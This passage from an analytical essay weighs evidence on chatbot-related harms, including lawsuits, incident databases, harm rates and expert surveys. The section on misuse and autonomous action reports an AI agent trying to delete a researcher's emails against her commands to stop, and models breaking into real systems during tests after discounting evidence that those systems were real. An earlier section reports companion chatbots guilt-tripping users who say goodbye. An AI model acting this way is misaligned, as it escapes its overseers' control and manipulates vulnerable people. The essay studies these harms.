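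In the petition attached to the Superior Court of California's order, lawyers allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to foster dependency through a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, constant availability and a habit of prolonging conversations. OpenAI denies that its goal is to hold people's attention. The evidence is stronger for apps sold as companions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In about four out of ten, the chatbot responded to "goodbye" with guilt, a teasing hint or another tactic to keep the user from leaving. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity on the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Such designs also lengthen conversations, and OpenAI says its safeguards are weakest in long ones.

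### Whether "misunderstanding" is the right name

New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and California requires the same for minors. Such reminders would help most if people were harmed because they believed they were talking to a human.

Users in the best-known cases do not seem to have mistaken the chatbot for a person. The New York Times reported that Setzer knew his chatbot was not a real person, and Character.AI displayed a notice above every chat that everything its characters say is made up. The Raines' case doesn't depend on their son having thought ChatGPT was human.

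Knowing that a chatbot isn't human may still weaken the effect. In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people felt less "heard" when they learned that an AI had written the reply. But the experiment tested a single exchange, not a relationship of several months. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may do little for people who chose it for that reason, and could deepen the distress of someone who already feels alone. To settle this, researchers would have to give reminders to a random half of a companion app's users for several months, then compare the two groups' distress and hours of use.

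People who know that a chatbot is a program may still wrongly believe that it cares about them, that its judgement is sound because it writes well (the mistake lawyers made when they trusted chatbots' citations), or that somebody will step in if they describe a plan.

Three lawsuits described by Tech Justice Law (2026) in October differ in the role that false beliefs about the technology may have played. Garrett Works wanted an authoritative, reliable source of information, and Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. Both allegedly developed psychosis over months of conversation. If they believed ChatGPT could provide these things, that false belief contributed to the harm. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, died by suicide after what his family's lawyers call philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. An argument can persuade someone who knows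 it came from a chatbot, so his case does not require a false belief about the technology.

"Misunderstanding" describes some of these cases but not all of them. In *Garcia* and *Raine*, the alleged harm came from a vulnerable teenager using a product that encouraged attachment and did not bring in anyone who could help. Correcting the teenager's beliefs about AI would not have changed how the product behaved.

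### The case against blaming the chatbot

Many people in crisis now talk to a chatbot, and some of them would have died whatever it wrote. This is essentially OpenAI's defence in *Raine*. In Habib's case, his lawyers answer this argument by stressing that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a 2018 study of 27 states by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that more than half of the people who died by suicide had no known mental health condition.

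A user's existing illness doesn't clear the company of responsibility. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. If he is right, the illness and the program may both have been necessary causes of his suicide attempt. American courts generally do not excuse a defendant because the injured person was unusually fragile.

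The lawsuits also have no comparison group. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the program had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either effect, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

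Some lonely people do report benefits. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from acting on or thinking about suicide. These are self-reports, again without a comparison group. De Freitas and colleagues provide better evidence in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness in the short term, about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos.

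Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Chatbots could also comfort most lonely users a little while badly harming a few, which an average would not show. Trials of this size also cannot measure deaths, because at the worldwide suicide rate, the chance of even one suicide among 981 people in four weeks is less than 1%.

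## Attempts to count and rank the harms

A lawsuit or court filing can show that a harm happened, but not how common it is. Showing that one harm is the largest would require figures for all of them on the same scale, which nobody has. The nearest substitutes are counts of news reports, estimates of how often a system causes harm in use, and surveys on which harms are worst.

### What the incident databases contain

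The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms involving every kind of AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars. Contributors submit mostly news articles, and editors combine the articles about one event into a numbered incident. A team at MIT then uses a language model to sort the incidents by type. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the totals for all years up to 10 June 2026:

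| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

The discrimination and toxicity category ranks third, but it also covers hateful and violent content, so discrimination alone is smaller. Human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance, is smaller still. This ranking understates the harm done by false beliefs because it splits that harm between categories. A legal precedent invented by a model probably counts as misinformation, although it did damage only because a lawyer believed it.

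Discrimination used to be more prominent. In 2015 and 2016, according to the AI Incident Database, the few reports were mainly about racism and sexism in search engines. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, writes that reports of discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents involving human-computer interaction rose. Reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, and 179 of them involved deepfakes, according to TechRound. (The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford, has 362 for the same year, as the United Nations University notes.)

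The newest entries look similar. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents that the database's editors added between May and July 2026. Fraud accounts for 27, political influence operations for 25, and fabricated citations and similar failures for 19. The group for civil rights and the power of public bodies has 8, and the group for jobs, pricing and profiling has 5. Discrimination has no group of its own, and even these last two include cases that have little to do with it, such as an alleged scheme to coordinate petrol prices.

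Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading these numbers as a measure of how often each harm occurs. Reports of faked videos in Kosovo's election led him to search back through the local press, and 14 of the 25 influence operations come from Kosovo. A similar search for incidents involving hiring software might have moved discrimination well up the list.

The choice of sample can also reverse the ranking. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) covers 319 incidents at AI vendors between 2011 and 2024, and discrimination and toxicity is the largest category, at 26%. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. Malicious use made up 43% of them and system failures 13%. Among the 1,901 incidents they could match to the filings of a company registered with the US securities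 regulator, malicious use fell to 8% and system failures rose to 30%. One reason is that the reports of nearly half the malicious use incidents named no company that had supplied or deployed the AI.

Many discrimination incidents, such as wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match, don't involve a language model. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a ranking of security weaknesses in language models against reported incidents. It excludes 2,394 incidents, more than a third of its collection, because they describe no such weakness. The excluded incidents include discriminatory hiring tools. This exclusion is sensible for security engineering, but a ranking limited to security weaknesses cannot show how discrimination compares with other harms.

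The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor, which it says listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm) in September 2026. The monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so one event can appear several times, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks how much coverage each gets over time. That coverage measures press attention, which can fall while a harm stays the same.

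### Misuse and autonomous action

Deliberate misuse leads the counts mainly because of fraud, whose share of incidents has risen every year since 2022, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. In one case that Atherton lists, a deepfake of Canada's prime minister helped scammers take nearly $1 million from an elderly person in Ontario. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said the attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, and that many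 are thought to involve AI. The attackers do not need to be prejudiced, and they understand their tools well. Their victims are often mistaken about who is speaking, as when they believe the voice on the phone is their daughter's, rather than about how a language model works.

Agents that exceed their instructions are a newer category of harm. The AI Incident Database (2026) noted a marked cluster of these incidents early in the year, and Atherton lists one agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite her commands to stop. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models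 had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. Neither biased web text nor a confused user explains these events. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal. If that is right, the case for ranking this harm highly depends on what more capable agents might do, since fraud has so far harmed people far more.

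### Why a rejected applicant is missing

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event reaches a database only after somebody detects the harm, recognises that an AI system caused it, records it, and gets the record to someone who reports it. An editor or a program then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. An applicant's case usually fails at the first two steps, because a standard rejection email doesn't mention that a program scored her. Even if she suspects discrimination, a single rejection doesn't prove it, and a journalist has nothing to report until someone finds a pattern.

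These obstacles compound. Suppose a fatal robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, and an unfair rejection has a 10% chance. The database would include about 53% of the crashes (0.9⁶) but only one in a million of the rejections (0.1⁶). These percentages are invented, but Mengesha and colleagues give a realistic example. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, nobody has the money to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

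A single incident in the database can also involve any number of people. Discord's reported banning of more than 8,000 users by mistake is one entry, and so is a fake picture of a missing puppy that scammers used to ask a Florida couple for money. Under the same rule, the lawsuit against Workday would count as one incident, although more than 15,000 people have joined it.

Companies could fill some of these gaps but rarely do. Allmendinger and colleagues compared their 1,901 incidents with the companies' securities filings, which have to list risks that matter to investors. The companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In more than half of the discrimination cases, the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. For stereotyping, toxic content and similar harms to groups, the share of incidents with no such mention fell from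 85% before 2024 to 3% since. But one general sentence about harmful content can count as a mention, and it doesn't show how many people a system has harmed.

### Colorado's AI Act

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have made companies look for some of the missing cases. It focused on "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. The law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. Most employers who used such a system would have had to assess it every year, tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and let them appeal to a human where feasible. Employers who discovered that their system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney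 general.

These duties never took effect. Legislators first postponed them from February to June 2026. In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Trump singled out the Colorado act, arguing that it might force models to produce false results. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires that people be told about automated decisions and given explanations of unfavourable ones. It drops the general duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Neither the original act's focus on discrimination nor its replacement shows how large that harm was compared with others. But the state lost a source of evidence, because the attorney general's file would have included cases unknown to the press.

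### How often a system does harm

A count also rises when more people use a system, even if the system is getting safer. Mengesha and colleagues therefore separate exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, from the harm per exposure. As an example, they estimate how many conversations Americans had with chatbots in which they sought support about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it:

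| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful replies per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The total rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. The trend is more believable than the totals, which are probably much too high. The totals are based partly on OpenAI's estimates of users in distress and partly on its scores for deliberately difficult test conversations, which exaggerate the harm in ordinary conversations.

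The best-known rate for discrimination comes from OpenAI's 2024 study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers tested how it answered the same requests under different names. They also used a language model to look for patterns in real conversations so that people didn't have to read them. They found no difference in overall quality between groups. Harmful stereotypes linked to the name appeared in about one response in 1,000 on average, and in up to one in 100 on some tasks with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. For example, when a user asked for simple projects for "ECE", the older model suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William.

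The study is now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI has replaced the models. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the language model used to rate the answers matched human ratings less closely for race than for sex. The researchers varied only the user's own name, so the rate does not cover how ChatGPT scores a stranger's résumé or reads a message in African American English. Later changes in the rate are difficult to track because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the standardised data needed to follow fairness over time does not exist.

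Even a reliable rate would not settle which harm is larger. Here is an invented comparison between a rare harm across a billion users and a common one in a small group:

| | Chatbot users | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed in a year | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share harmed | 0.01% | 20% |
| People harmed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Loss per person | $5 | $5,000 |
| Total loss | $500,000 | $500 million |

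The chatbot users each get a stereotyped suggestion that wastes a little of their time, and the applicants each lose several weeks' pay. Both groups are the same size, but the applicants' total loss is a thousand times as large. The stereotyped suggestions would have to reach 100 million people, or one user in ten, to match that loss. If the rare harm were a death, the first column would be much worse. How much worse depends on the value of a life compared with a job, which counting incidents can't determine.

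Giudici and colleagues tried to account for severity. They used the MIT data, which include ratings of each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, and measured how far the ratings for each kind lean towards the severe end. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest, at 0.359. Differential treatment was fifth, at 0.305, ahead of physical harm at 0.273. But the measure covers all 1,498 incidents, most of which injured nobody, so a rare but deadly harm gets a low score.

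Giudici and colleagues' second method ranks environmental and infrastructure harm first, and they suggest that these categories may deserve a closer look. The method measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels of severity above zero. If every incident had the lowest of these ratings, a category would score about 0.462 on the main index. Environmental harm scores 0.461, which means it ranks first because hardly any incident in the database did serious environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not mean greater severity, so the index cannot be used to rank harms.

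### What experts and the public put first

The MIT AI Risk Repository, whose categories the incident tracker uses, catalogues risks without ranking them. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 types. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the same repository, lists unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, and overreliance as separate types. When the repository opened in 2024 with a smaller collection, more than half of the frameworks discussed discrimination and misrepresentation. This count reflects how many experts had thought of the problem but doesn't measure how serious they considered it.

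Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 risks in late 2025. Between the survey's three rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers. The experts expected the most severe harm over the next five years to come from AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Neither discrimination nor overreliance was in the top five, but the experts gave all 24 risks, including these two, more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

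The severity scale may have put discrimination at a disadvantage. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democratic norms. A bioweapon fits that definition more readily than a million separate rejections, but if each rejection cost someone $100,000 in lifetime pay, the losses would also reach the $100 billion threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm, and that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. The survey also asked about future harms from all AI, so it cannot show which harm language models cause most today.

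In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey about AI, published in April 2025, more US adults were highly concerned about inaccurate information (66%) than about bias in decisions made by AI (55%). The same was true of the AI experts whom Pew surveyed separately (70% and 55%). The two groups differed most on job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts. Pew asked about each concern separately instead of asking which was worst, so a difference of one or two points between concerns means little.

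Some researchers fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms like discrimination. Gebru, Bender and colleagues argued this in 2023 when they objected to the call for a pause. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

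This is good evidence against the idea that an ordinary reader has a fixed amount of worry to divide among harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said after reading a few headlines. A person can worry about one harm without worrying less about another, but a research funder with one grant to award, or a legislature with time for one AI bill, has to choose between them.
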